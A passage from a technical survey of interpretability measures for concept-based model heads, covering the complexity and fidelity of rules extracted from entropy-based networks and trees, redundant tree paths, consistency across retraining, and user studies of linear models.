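2. It runs a set of examples through the model and turns each remaining concept score into "true" (0.5 or more) or "false". It does the same with the network's output for the class.
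3. It lists the results as rows of a truth table. Barbiero and colleagues call the table "empirical" because it contains only combinations that occur in the data, some of them many times.
4. It turns every row with a positive output into a rule, by joining the true concepts and the negations of the false ones with AND.
5. It ranks the rules by how many examples they cover and joins them with OR, one at a time, as long as this improves the formula's accuracy on validation data.

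The complexity of the explanation is then the number of "terms" in the formula. This must mean the total number of conditions, because one of the printed formulas has five groups of ten conditions and a reported complexity of 50. In logic, a term usually means a whole group of conditions joined by AND, and the caption of the paper's results describes complexity differently again, as the number of terms in each such group. The total is the same quantity as Margot and Luta's index, calculated for each class and averaged.

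Two of these steps can shorten the formula without making the network any simpler. The first keeps a concept if its total γ is within about 0.69 × τ of the largest total (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). The paper uses a τ of 0.7 for bird species and 5 for a task with handwritten digits, so the allowed gaps were about 0.5 and 3.5. On data about countries' political systems, the average complexity ranged from 1.6 to 3.3 conditions as τ and the strength of the entropy penalty varied, an effect the paper describes as minor. In the last step, the program leaves out rare combinations that don't improve accuracy, although the network still has to handle them. A low count can therefore mean that the formula is incomplete, which is why the paper also reports fidelity.

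The averages are low for most tasks. For birds, the formulas average 3.74 conditions per species. The formula for the Rhinoceros Auklet has two conditions, medium size and buff legs, while the Least Flycatcher's has ten, eight of them negations. With 200 species, the whole set has about 750 conditions.

A count also doesn't show whether the formulas for different classes overlap or leave some cases uncovered. In one run on intensive care data, the formula for recovery was "no liver disease, no stroke and no malignancy". The formula for non-recovery was "malignancy, or high age and first-day intravenous fluids outside the normal range". Each has three conditions. An elderly patient with abnormal fluids and none of the three diseases satisfies both formulas. A younger patient who has had a stroke but has no malignancy satisfies neither. The network predicts an outcome for both patients, but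 a reader can't tell from the formulas alone which one.

### The same function with fewer conditions

The procedure can produce two rules where one condition would do. Barbiero and colleagues give the example

(person AND nose) OR (NOT person AND nose).

One of the two rules holds whenever there is a nose, with or without a person, and neither holds when there is no nose. The formula is therefore equivalent to "nose". Simplifying it reduces two rules and four conditions to one rule and one condition. Standard methods such as the Quine–McCluskey algorithm find these cases by merging rules that differ only in whether one concept is true or false.

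The sparrow head shows the same effect on a function that needs several rules. Its full truth table has eight rows, and four of them give Le Conte's. Written out row by row, the formula has four rules with three conditions each, or 12 conditions in total. Merging reduces it to the familiar three rules and six conditions. However, the merged rules overlap, and some readers may prefer the longer formula because its rules never do.

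The count also depends on the data. If no bird in the dataset has a warm eyebrow, a warm chest and stripes, that row is missing from the empirical table. The merged formula then has two rules, "warm eyebrow and no stripes" and "warm chest and no stripes", with four conditions in total. The count has fallen by a third although the head has not changed, and the formula is wrong for any later bird with all three features.

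Comparisons between methods can depend on whether a program simplifies the formulas. Barbiero and colleagues also converted decision trees into formulas and counted their conditions. On the intensive-care data, the trees averaged 66.6 conditions and the entropy-based networks 3.5. But the first two rules printed for one of these trees both predict recovery and differ only in their last condition, which requires first-day fluids to be in the normal range in one rule and outside it in the other. Merging them would replace ten conditions with four. Tree-learning programs often produce such pairs because they split a group whenever this makes the two parts more uniform, even if both parts then get the same label. The trees' formulas would probably still have been longer after simplification, but part of the reported gap comes from the way they were written out.

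A count can also depend on which combinations of concepts a program treats as possible. In the digit task, the concepts are the ten digits and the label is "even" or "odd". The extracted formula for "even" has five rules, one per even digit, and each rule also states that the image is none of the other nine digits, which makes 50 conditions in total. If all 1,024 combinations of the ten concepts can occur, no two of these rules can be merged, and the formula cannot be shortened. But an image normally shows exactly one digit, so "zero or two or four or six or eight" is enough, with five conditions. The two versions differ only when the first stage marks several digits at once. If it marks both "two" and "seven", the short formula gives "even" and the long one does not.

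### Nine terms as a limit

Barbiero and colleagues plot the complexity of each method's formulas against their error. A vertical line at about 9 marks the maximum complexity that laypeople can handle, according to the caption. Few papers on concept-based heads give a specific limit, so the basis for this one is important.

The caption cites three publications on short-term or working memory, none of which tested whether people can read logical rules. George Miller's 1956 paper is titled *The magical number seven, plus or minus two*, and the upper end of that range is 9. Nelson Cowan's 2001 paper is titled *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*. The third is a 2014 review of working memory by Ma, Husain and Bays.

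A limit of 4 conditions instead of 9 would have changed which methods pass. The formulas of the entropy-based networks average between 3.1 and 3.7 conditions on three of the four datasets, so they pass under either limit there. Bayesian Rule Lists, an older method for learning rules, average 8.87 conditions on the bird data, and the ψ network averages 5.4 on the political data, so both pass at 9 but would fail at 4.

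Memory span is a doubtful guide in any case, because someone who has a rule in front of them doesn't need to memorize it. They can check one condition at a time and only need to remember whether any has failed so far. In the fourth dataset, the entropy-based network's formula for even digits has 50 conditions, more than five times the supposed limit, but anyone who knows what an even number is can apply it immediately because its structure is so regular. A formula with eight unrelated conditions, half of them negated, would be under the limit but would probably take longer to apply.

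Like NEC, the limit applies to one class at a time, not to the whole head. Some experiments have had people read rules, and these are a better basis for a limit.

### A new rule for every input

The extraction procedure produces explanations of two sizes. The explanation for a single image is one row of the truth table, which has ten conditions in the digit task. The explanation for the whole class combines all the positive rows, which have 50 conditions in total. Heads that generate a new expression for each input have no fixed formula for the class.

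One of these is DCR (Deep Concept Reasoner, 2023). Its first stage represents each concept by a vector as well as a truth value. Small neural networks use these vectors to determine whether each concept appears in the rule and, if so, whether it must be present or absent. The head then applies the rule to the truth values. A typical rule might be "hooked bill and not white belly". Another bird with the same truth values may get a different rule, because its vectors may be different.

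For each concept, a rule can require its presence, require its absence or leave it out, so k concepts allow 3^k rules. Six concepts allow 729 rules, and 112 allow more than 10^53. The complexity that De Santis and colleagues call infinite is therefore finite if one counts only distinct rules, but nobody could read 10^53 of them. Researchers can collect and summarize the rules that the head produces for a test set, but this doesn't reveal which rule it will produce for a new input.

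Concept-based Memory Reasoner (CMR, 2024) learns a fixed collection of rules for each label during training. For each input, a neural network picks one of these rules, and the head applies it to the concepts. The collection is finite, so a person can print it. If there are ten rules for each of 200 species and five conditions per rule, a reader has five conditions to check for one rule and 10,000 for the whole collection.

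The network that selects the rule is a black box, as in the model of De Santis and colleagues with two sets of weights. But the printed collection of rules still allows some general conclusions. If all ten rules for a species require a hooked bill, the head cannot predict that species for a bird without one, whichever rule the network selects. Only CMR allows this kind of check, yet a count of conditions per decision would rate CMR and DCR about equally.

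### Depth, leaves and path length

A tree can be measured by its path lengths, its depth and its number of leaves, which are the end points where it gives a label. The path length for an input is the number of tests from the top of the tree to that input's leaf, and the depth is the longest path length. If every test has two outcomes, the tree has one fewer test than it has leaves.

As an example, take an invented head that classifies a bird as a seabird if it has a hooked bill and webbed feet, or if it has long wings and a gray back. A tree for this function can start with the bill. If the bill is hooked, it tests for webbed feet, and if the feet are webbed too, the bird is a seabird. In all other cases it tests for long wings and then, if the wings are long, for a gray back. Because the tree needs the last two tests in two different places, it has six tests and seven leaves:

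| Path | Label | Path length | Conditions that settle the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| hooked bill, webbed feet | seabird | 2 | hooked bill, webbed feet |
| hooked bill, no webbed feet, long wings, gray back | seabird | 4 | long wings, gray back |
| hooked bill, no webbed feet, long wings, no gray back | other | 4 | no webbed feet, no gray back |
| hooked bill, no webbed feet, no long wings | other | 3 | no webbed feet, no long wings |
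| no hooked bill, long wings, gray back | seabird | 3 | long wings, gray back |
| no hooked bill, long wings, no gray back | other | 3 | no hooked bill, no gray back |
| no hooked bill, no long wings | other | 2 | no hooked bill, no long wings |

The tree has a depth of 4. Its average path length depends on which birds it classifies. If all 16 combinations of the four concepts are equally common, the average is 42/16, or about 2.6. If 50 out of 100 birds take the first path, 40 take the last, and two take each of the others, the average is 2.14. If every bird takes one of the two longest paths, it is 4. The tree is the same in all three cases, so a paper that reports an average path length should also specify the data it was computed on.

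With yes/no concepts, a path never needs to test the same concept twice, so the depth can't exceed the number of concepts. With continuous scores it can, because a path may test whether the score for stripes is at least 0.2, then at least 0.5, then below 0.8. Zhang and colleagues merge such tests into a single condition, here "between 0.5 and 0.8". A path then has at most one condition per concept, and can have far fewer conditions than tests.

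Merging doesn't make the thresholds more meaningful. One tree that Barbiero and colleagues trained on the digit data tests whether the score for "nine" is below 0.0000197. This counts as one condition, just as "hooked bill" does, but a person would have trouble saying what it means. Such tests can indicate leakage. Ragkousis and Parbhoo first fit a tree to yes/no concepts and then extend it using the probabilities of concepts it has already tested. They keep the minimum number of examples per leaf unchanged, so any additional tests must come from the extra information in the probabilities. In their method, the part of a path beyond the yes/no tree shows where the head uses leaked information. A count of levels alone would not separate that part from the rest of the path.

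### Training a network to resemble a small tree

Path length can also be a training target. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, wanted neural networks whose decisions a person could step through, and introduced a penalty called tree regularization. Training minimizes

prediction error + λ × Ω(W),

where W stands for all the weights of the network and Ω(W) is the average path length of a decision tree that imitates it. To calculate Ω, a program runs the training examples through the network, turns the outputs into yes/no predictions, and fits a tree to those predictions instead of the true labels. It then prunes the tree and averages the number of tests over the examples.

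Training a network normally requires knowing how a small change in each weight would change the penalty, and fitting a tree doesn't provide this. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a second, small network to estimate the average path length from the first network's weights. They trained it on 50 or 100 examples at a time, each pairing a set of weights with its true average path length. Some examples came from recent stages of the first network's training. There were too few of these early on, so they added examples with random weights.

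They chose average path length over the number of nodes because it equals the number of yes/no checks a person has to make for a typical input. They argue that counting nodes might penalize an accurate tree that has short paths for most inputs and complicated logic for a few unusual ones. Average path length is a sensible choice if the reader wants to simulate single decisions. It is less suitable for reading the whole head, because the average hides the complicated logic for unusual inputs.

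The penalty worked as intended in their experiments. They measured accuracy by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 when every positive case ranks above every negative one. On an artificial task, networks with tree regularization reached an AUC of about 0.9 with an average path length of 10. Networks with the usual penalties on weight size needed an average path length of more than 25 to reach the same AUC. Trees trained directly on the data were less accurate at short path lengths. Their medical tasks used vital signs and laboratory results as inputs, not predicted concepts, but the penalty could apply in the same way to a head that is a neural network.

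A short path is not evidence of a simple network if the tree imitates the network badly. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019), a later paper on the method, explains that the accuracy setting for the tree stays fixed during training so that the tree has to model the network well. Otherwise, a very coarse tree could lower the penalty without making the network simpler. Even so, the tree agrees with the network on most inputs but not all.

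Wu and colleagues describe their trees, with path lengths of up to 25, as small enough to simulate by hand. By the standard of Barbiero and colleagues, a single path of that length would have almost three times as many conditions as a layperson can handle. Both figures are each group's own judgment. Wu and colleagues showed some trees to a clinician, who found them helpful, but did not time anyone following a path of 25 tests.

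### Paths that are longer than the reason

The last column of the table above lists the smallest set of conditions on each path that settles the label. A set of conditions settles the label if every input that meets them gets that label, whatever its other concepts are. For a bird with a hooked bill, no webbed feet, long wings and a gray back, the tree makes four tests. But any bird with long wings and a gray back is a seabird in this model, so the bill and the feet are irrelevant. Five of the seven paths have at least one redundant test. The paths have between two and four tests, but the smallest set has two conditions on every path.

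The redundancy here comes from the structure of trees, because a test near the top is part of every path below it, even where it doesn't affect the label. It isn't a sign of bad training, since no tree with fewer than six tests computes this function. Copying the three paths to "seabird" as rules gives nine conditions, although the function needs only four.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, studied this problem in detail. Their method for finding redundant tests is easy to follow by hand. For the four-test path to "seabird", take each path to "other" and list the concepts on which the two disagree:

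- The path that differs only in the last test disagrees on the gray back.
- The path with a hooked bill, no webbed feet and no long wings disagrees on the wings.
- The path with no hooked bill, long wings and no gray back disagrees on the bill and the back.
- The path with no hooked bill and no long wings disagrees on the bill and the wings.

A set of conditions settles the label if it contains at least one concept from each list, because every path to the other label is then blocked. The wings and the back are enough. A program can also start with all the conditions on the path and remove them one at a time, keeping only those whose removal would open a path to another label. This is fast even for large trees. The result has no unnecessary conditions, but another set may be smaller. Finding the smallest set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases.

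Even trees optimized for small size can contain redundant tests. One published tic-tac-toe tree, made by a program for "optimal sparse" trees, has a path with five tests, only two of which are necessary. The path checks the center and all four corners for an x, but an x in the top-right and bottom-right corners already determines the label. In the optimal sparse trees that Izza and colleagues took from the literature, between 55% and 75% of paths contained redundant tests. In some trees that they trained on more complex datasets, a path had more than seven times as many redundant features as necessary ones.

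They also prove that the gap has no upper limit. Suppose a label applies if at least one of m concepts is present. In any order, the tree has to check the concepts one by one until it finds one that is present. Its longest positive path has m tests, with the first m − 1 concepts absent and the last present, but the last condition alone is enough for the label to apply. With ten concepts, the depth is 10 and the reason has one condition. If each concept is independently present in half of all inputs, the average path length is just under 2, so the long path would barely affect the measure that Wu and colleagues use.

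Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. This seems too strong, because the right measure of length depends on the task. Someone who simulates the tree doesn't know in advance which tests will turn out to be redundant, so they have to make all four, and path length is the right measure of their work. The smaller set is more useful to someone who already has the label and wants the reason for it. In Izza and colleagues' example, unnecessary conditions could distract a physician from the symptoms that are crucial for the diagnosis.

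A label may also have several reasons. A bird with all four features is a seabird because of its bill and feet, and equally because of its wings and back. The tree tests the bill and feet first, so its path includes only those. As with the formula for even digits, the reasons also depend on which inputs are possible. If any combination of digits can occur, the label "even" for an image of a two depends on ten conditions, but if each image has exactly one digit, "two" is sufficient. Izza and colleagues' method can account for such constraints.

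A short reason can be slow to verify. To confirm from the tree that long wings and a gray back are enough to determine the label, a reader has to follow every path that such a bird could take. There are three paths, with two, four and three tests, and all end in "seabird".

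## How well extracted rules match the head

A program can extract short formulas from a neural head partly because the formulas leave out some of what the network does. Fidelity measures how much this matters. It is the share of inputs on which the rules give the same output as the head:

fidelity = (inputs on which the rules and the head agree) / (all inputs tested).

True labels don't enter into it, so rules that reproduce every one of the head's mistakes have perfect fidelity.

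### Fidelity and two kinds of accuracy

Suppose a head and its extracted rules both classify 100 sparrows, each of which belongs to one of the two species:

| Sparrows | Head | Rules | Same output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | right | right | yes |
| 10 | right | wrong | no |
| 8 | wrong | right | no |
| 2 | wrong | wrong | yes |

The head is right on 90% of birds and the rules on 88%, but fidelity is only 82%. With the same two accuracies, fidelity could be as low as 78%, if the head and the rules were never wrong on the same bird, or as high as 98%, if the rules made all of the head's mistakes and got another 2% of birds wrong. Similar accuracies are therefore weak evidence that the rules describe the head.

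Whether fidelity or accuracy matters more depends on why the rules are extracted. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021), in *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*, distinguish two purposes. One is to explain why a model makes its decisions, which requires high fidelity. The other is to use the model only as a teacher for a small tree or rule set that predicts well, which requires high accuracy.

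Papers don't always use "fidelity" to describe the rules themselves. In *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts*, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2022) trained an entropy-based network to imitate a graph neural network, whose inputs are sets of linked nodes such as the atoms of a molecule. They then extracted formulas from the imitation. Their fidelity score compares the imitation with the graph network, and their accuracy score compares the formulas with the true labels. Neither score compares the formulas with the graph network, which is the comparison a reader of the formulas would want.

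### What rounding loses

Most extraction programs turn each concept score into "true" or "false" first. Here are two birds and the outputs of the sparrow head from the beginning, 2 × eyebrow + 1 × chest − 2 × stripes − 0.5:

| | Warm eyebrow | Warm chest | Stripes | Head's score | Head's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | Le Conte's |
| Bird 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −1.0 | Savannah |

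With a threshold of 0.5, both birds have a warm eyebrow, no warm chest and stripes, so no formula over the rounded concepts can match the head on both.

Rounding the concepts limits fidelity, however long the formula is. For each combination of rounded concepts, the best formula gives the output that the head gives most often. If 100 test birds share the combination above, and the head labels 60 of them Le Conte's and 40 Savannah, even the best formula disagrees with the head on 40. The total of these disagreements over all combinations is the loss from rounding alone. Any further disagreement comes from shortening the formula. The loss from rounding is easy to calculate, and papers would be more informative if they reported it alongside fidelity.

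Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that different inputs can have the same rounded concepts, and suggest splitting a concept into finer ones. "Faint stripes" and "bold stripes" would separate the two birds, but the formulas would probably get longer.

Changing the threshold can also make the rules match the head, though not for every bird. At 0.7, bird 1 has a warm eyebrow and no stripes, bird 2 has only stripes, and the three sparrow rules from the beginning match the head on both. But a third bird with feature scores of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1 gets a score of 0.6 from the head, which labels it Le Conte's. The rules match this label at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7, where the bird has none of the three features. Users of the software for entropy-based networks can set this threshold and another for the network's output, according to PyTorch Explain's *Logic explanations for entropy-based LENs*,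 so the same head can have different fidelities in different papers.

Leaving out concepts has a similar effect. The formula of an entropy-based network omits all concepts with a relative importance below 0.5, but the network only scales their scores down. A concept with an importance of 0.4 still affects the output, with its score reduced to 40% of its original value.

Designers can avoid the rounding loss by rounding before the head instead of after it. Azzolin and colleagues rounded the concepts fed into their imitation network. Without rounding, the network still matched the graph model well but its formulas did not. Rounding more than doubled the formulas' fidelity. In a concept bottleneck model, rounding before the head would instead lower the head's accuracy, and that loss is easier to see.

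### Which inputs the test uses

Fidelity also depends on the inputs used to measure it. The shortened sparrow formula with two rules came from data that lacked one of the eight combinations. Its fidelity is 100% on that data but 87.5% on all eight combinations.

The difference matters for concept bottleneck models because users can edit concept scores. Changing "no stripes" to "stripes" may create a combination that never occurs in the data, and fidelity computed on ordinary test images doesn't measure whether the rules still match the head there. Barbiero and colleagues call their fidelities "out-of-distribution", which normally means measured on inputs unlike the training data, but they describe ordinary cross-validation. They split the data into five parts and tested on each part after training on the others.

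Some researchers deliberately measure fidelity on a narrower set of inputs. A catalogue of evaluation methods by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, includes versions of fidelity measured only on real or artificial examples close to one input. These versions suit an explanation of a single decision, but they don't show whether the rules describe the whole head.

### Many classes and the base-rate problem

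A head for 200 bird species gives one label per bird, but an extraction program produces 200 separate formulas. For a particular bird, several of them may apply, or none. Suppose a test set has 100 birds:

- For 78 birds, only the formula for the head's species applies.
- For 6 birds, only the formula for some other species applies.
- For 10 birds, no formula applies.
- For 6 birds, two formulas apply, and one of them is for the head's species.

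At least four fidelities are possible for these invented results:

| Way of counting | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| A bird counts as a match only if the head's species is the only one whose formula applies | 78% |
| A bird also counts if the head's species is one of two | 84% |
| Birds with no formula or two formulas are left out | 92.9% |
| Each of the 200 formulas is compared with the head separately | 99.86% |

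The last row involves 20,000 comparisons. Each of the 6 birds with the wrong formula causes two disagreements, since one formula applies when it shouldn't and another fails to apply. The 10 birds with no formula and the 6 with two formulas cause one disagreement each. That makes 28 disagreements, or 0.14% of the comparisons.

This way of counting inflates fidelity because nearly all of the comparisons are trivial. If the head assigns all 200 species equally often, the formula for any one species should apply to one bird in 200. A formula that never applies therefore agrees with the head 99.5% of the time, and 200 such formulas would have a fidelity of 99.5% without classifying any birds.

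The F1 score is a common remedy. For one species, it is

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses),

where a hit is a bird to which both the head and the formula assign the species, a false alarm is a bird that only the formula assigns to it, and a miss is a bird that only the head does. Birds that neither assigns to the species don't count, so a formula that never applies scores 0. In the example there are 84 hits, 12 false alarms and 16 misses over all species, which gives an F1 of 85.7%. DFKI's catalogue also mentions computing fidelity for each class when some classes are rare, and using precision (the share of a rule's cases that it gets right) for single rules.

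The problem can also occur with few classes. If a head predicts recovery for 80% of patients, a formula that predicts recovery for everyone has a fidelity of 80%.

### The fidelities of entropy-based networks

Barbiero and colleagues report these results in percent. The formulas' accuracy is an average of the F1 scores for each class, measured against the true labels. The last column is for the ψ network's formulas.

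| Dataset | Network's accuracy | Formulas' accuracy | Fidelity | Fidelity, ψ network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care (MIMIC-II) | 79.05 | 66.93 | 79.11 | 51.63 |
| Political systems (V-Dem) | 94.51 | 89.88 | 90.90 | 69.67 |
| Even and odd digits (MNIST) | 99.81 | 99.62 | 99.63 | 65.68 |
| Birds (CUB) | 92.95 | 95.24 | 99.86 | 77.34 |

They conclude that the formulas' predictions almost always match the network's, except on the intensive-care data, and that this makes the approach very close to a transparent model. This seems right for digits. For political systems, fidelity is 90.90%, so the two predictions differ in about one case in eleven, which is a lot for a description meant to stand in for the model.

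The political formulas overlap, like the intensive-care ones. A country satisfies both the formula for electoral democracies and the one for other countries if it has clean elections, elected officials and civil society participation but unequal access to power. Whether the country counts as a match depends on how a program resolves the conflict.

The bird result is the highest of the four and the hardest to interpret. The paper defines fidelity as how well the explanation matches the network's predictions, but gives no equation for it. *Logic explanation metrics*, in the documentation for the accompanying PyTorch Explain software, describes a function that tests the logic formula for one class at a time, but lists no function for fidelity.

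The other results also leave it unclear whether fidelity was measured one species at a time. If the formulas gave the network's label for 99.86% of birds, their accuracy should be close to the network's, but they score 95.24% and the network 92.95%. This gap only hints that each species was tested separately, because the two accuracies are different measures. The ψ network's result suggests the opposite. If its 77.34% fidelity came from separate tests, about 45 of its 200 formulas would disagree with the network on a typical bird, which would be hard to reconcile with the formulas' average F1 of 76.10%.

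It is therefore unclear whether 99.86% should be compared with the 99.5% that formulas would score if they never applied. The formulas could fail for one or two birds in 1,000, or for as many as one in four.

### More rules, more fidelity

Longer rule sets can match a head more closely. For the sparrow head with yes/no concepts, suppose all eight combinations are equally common. Always predicting the default label, Savannah, matches the head on four of them, a fidelity of 50%. Adding the rule "warm eyebrow and no stripes" raises fidelity to 75%, adding "warm chest and no stripes" raises it to 87.5%, and adding "warm eyebrow and warm chest" raises it to 100%. The last two rules add only one combination each because they overlap with earlier rules. If those two combinations were rare in a dataset, leaving out the last two rules would lower fidelity only slightly.

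Matching a model with many inputs can take far more rules. Ramon and colleagues cite earlier work on text classifiers in which a close match took hundreds of rules. They attribute this to how rarely each input is active. In one dataset on Facebook "likes", users had liked an average of 170 out of 55,814 pages, so a rule about one page applies to very few people. They instead build rules from broader categories of pages or words, which they call metafeatures, and found that these rules matched the original model better. The same should apply to concept bottleneck models with thousands of narrow concepts, although people would have to understand the broader concepts.

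Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, also found that the vocabulary of the rules can matter more than their number. They worked with a related kind of model, a linear classifier for the nodes of a graph. In the Cora dataset, for example, it assigns research papers to topics using the words in each paper and in nearby papers in the citation network. They compared their rules with those of an earlier method, LogicXGNN, and limited both to decision trees with a depth of 12:

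| Dataset | Method | Fidelity | Rules | Average conditions per rule | Nodes covered by the ten most common rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | new | 90.7% | 77 | 8.05 | 79.8% |
| Cora | LogicXGNN | 78.6% | 318 | 9.41 | 34.6% |
| Citeseer | new | 83.5% | 72 | 9.49 | 85.5% |
| Citeseer | LogicXGNN | 76.6% | 445 | 9.64 | 20.4% |
| PubMed | new | 99.9% | 31 | 4.21 | 98.8% |
| PubMed | LogicXGNN | 69.7% | 153 | 7.62 | 53.4% |

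The new method has higher fidelity with far fewer rules on all three datasets. For each node, it first finds a minimal set of words that guarantees the model's label. A condition about a word is true only if the word is in this set, so a word can appear in a paper and still count as absent. Finding the set requires the model's weights and predicted label, so a reader who has only the papers and the rules can't check the conditions, and therefore can't use the rules to predict the model's output. The conditions' dependence on the predicted label may also explain part of the high fidelity.

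Fidelity also doesn't depend on whether the concepts mean anything to people. Azzolin and colleagues varied the number of concepts that their method learned for a set of artificial graphs. When the number went from two to eight, fidelity rose only from 0.93 to 0.95, while concept purity, which measures how well each concept groups similar patterns together, rose from 0.42 to 0.91.

### Consistency across training runs

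A formula can match one head closely and still change completely when someone retrains the model. Barbiero and colleagues measured how much the formulas change by training each method five times, on different parts of the data, and counting how often the same concepts appeared. Suppose the five formulas for a species all include a hooked bill, two include a black back, one includes long wings and one includes gray legs. The frequencies are 100%, 40%, 20% and 20%, so the consistency, which is their average, is 45%. If only concepts that appear at least once count, the lowest possible consistency with five runs is 20%, not 0.

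| Dataset | Entropy-based network | Decision tree | Bayesian Rule Lists | ψ network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 28.75% | 40.49% | 30.48% | 27.62% |
| Political systems | 46.25% | 72.00% | 73.33% | 38.00% |
| Digits | 100.00% | 41.67% | 100.00% | 96.00% |
| Birds | 35.52% | 21.47% | 42.86% | 41.43% |

Barbiero and colleagues report that Bayesian Rule Lists are the most consistent method, closely followed by their own entropy-based network. The averages across all four datasets support this order, but the entropy-based network ranks second only because of its perfect score on the digit dataset. That score is guaranteed because each of its rules mentions all ten digits. On the other three datasets, average consistency is 49% for Bayesian Rule Lists, 45% for decision trees, 37% for entropy-based networks and 36% for ψ networks.

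The measure is also crude because it counts concepts rather than whole conditions. A formula that requires stripes would look the same as one that requires their absence. Two formulas with no concepts in common can also make nearly identical predictions if their concepts are correlated, and the measure would not show this.

Consistency can be low even when the extraction worked, because the five networks may use different concepts, in which case faithful formulas should differ. A formula with low consistency may describe one trained network correctly, but it is a poor basis for general claims about the birds or patients, and anyone who has memorized it has to learn a new one after the next training run.

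### What a mismatch means for the reader

People who simulate the rules without mistakes still predict the head's output only as often as the rules match it. With a fidelity of 79.11%, they would be wrong about the network for roughly one patient in five. Their own mistakes usually make this worse. If there are two labels, and a reader applies the rules correctly with probability a regardless of whether the rules match the head, the reader's answer matches the head's with probability

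fidelity × a + (1 − fidelity) × (1 − a).

If the extracted rules match the head 90.90% of the time and a reader predicts the rules' output correctly 95% of the time, the reader's prediction matches the head's output 86.8% of the time. This figure includes cases where the reader's mistake cancels out a mismatch between the rules and the head.

A reader can't tell from the printed rules which inputs are affected. Many are probably borderline, like bird 1, whose score of 0.6 for stripes rounds to "true" although the head treats it as weak evidence. People are also most likely to want an explanation for borderline cases.

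High fidelity helps even less with verifying a general property. According to the three sparrow rules, no bird with stripes and without a warm chest is a Le Conte's sparrow. But the head labels bird 1, which has stripes and no warm chest, as a Le Conte's sparrow. One such bird makes the general statement false for the head, even if the rules match the head on 99.9% of inputs, so someone who needs a guarantee has to check the head itself.

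### When extraction is worth it

The best argument for extraction is that it can reveal mistakes nobody was looking for. Azzolin and colleagues trained a graph model on artificial graphs that could contain a house, a grid and a wheel. Graphs with exactly two of these shapes belonged to class 1, and all others belonged to class 0. The extracted formula for class 1 also included graphs with all three shapes. It correctly described the model, which misclassified every such graph in the training data. These graphs were rare and absent from the test set, so test accuracy could not have exposed the problem.

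Extraction worked here because the imitation network learned from the graph model's outputs, including its mistakes. Barbiero and colleagues' procedure seems less suited to finding mistakes, because it adds a rule to the formula only if the rule improves accuracy on validation data. If accuracy means agreement with the true labels, the procedure will tend to leave out a rule that correctly describes one of the network's mistakes.

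Formulas are also easier to test than many other explanations. Unlike a list of important concepts, a formula makes predictions, so anyone with the model can count how often they differ from the model's. *PyTorch, Explain! A Python Library for Logic Explained Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a formula that identifies wolves by snow and trees. Even if such a formula matched the model's predictions only 90% of the time, it would be a good reason to look at the training photographs.

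The argument is weaker when the goal is a set of accurate rules. In the experiments with entropy-based networks, the rules that Bayesian Rule Lists learned directly from the data were more accurate than the extracted formulas on all four datasets. They were also longer, averaging 58 conditions against 3.5 on the intensive-care data, and much slower to produce. On the bird dataset, learning them took about three days, while training the entropy-based network and extracting its formulas took three minutes.

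A designer can also discard the network after extraction and use the formulas as the head. Fidelity is then no longer a concern, because there is no separate network for the formulas to match. However, the model loses any accuracy advantage the network had over the formulas, and the designer must decide how to label inputs that satisfy several formulas or none.

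## Tests with people on weighted heads

If the number of nonzero weights is a good proxy for readability, people should do worse as that number rises. Several studies have tested people on weighted sums, but none of those below varied the number of weights in the head of a concept bottleneck model. They used apartment prices, artificial yes/no labels, and photographs of scenes and objects, so applying their results to concept heads takes some judgment.

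### Two weights or eight

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran the largest of these studies, with 3,800 people in four experiments and hypotheses that they registered in advance. Participants estimated what apartments in New York had sold for, with help from a linear model:

price in dollars = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000.

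Some participants got this two-feature model. Others got a model with the same two weights and constant, plus six more weights for features such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. About half of each group saw the weights, and the other half saw the model's predictions without them. In concept-head terms, the experiment compares a single output with two nonzero weights to one with eight.

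Of the 1,250 participants in the first experiment, 998 had a model and the rest worked without one. They practiced on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, those with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw the prediction, then gave their own estimate of the price. The simulation error is the absolute difference between the guess and the model's prediction. The 2021 version of the paper gives these averages for the first ten apartments, which had ordinary layouts and sold for about $1.2 million on average:

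| | Weights visible | Weights hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Two features | $132,000 | $206,000 |
| Eight features | $261,000 | $239,000 |

Seeing the weights reduced the error by about a third when there were two, but when there were eight, participants who saw them did slightly worse than those who didn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices one-tenth as high, gave the same pattern.

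This is the best evidence that simulation gets harder as weights are added. The two models' predictions for these ten apartments were the same when rounded to the nearest $100,000, so only the presentation differed.

The result is more surprising because the six extra weights had so little effect. According to the predictions in the paper's appendix, together they never changed the predicted price of any of the ten apartments by more than about $75,000, and the average change was about $32,000. A participant who ignored all six would have reached the correct rounded prediction every time. People apparently did not ignore them, or could not tell that it was safe to. A displayed weight can therefore hinder the reader even when it hardly affects the output. This is a point in favor of NEC, which counts every nonzero weight, over NCC, which may leave out weights that contribute little.

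Arithmetic explains only part of the effect, because the error was lower for two features than for eight even when the weights were hidden ($206,000 against $239,000). Someone who knows that a price depends only on bathrooms and floor area can learn the pattern from examples.

### Counting operations instead of weights

A weight count ignores the additions and comparisons that a reader also has to make. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, proposed counting every operation a program performs to run the model on one input. In principle, this puts trees, linear models and neural networks on the same scale. They rewrote the prediction code of a standard library in plain Python and counted the arithmetic and true/false operations as the code ran.

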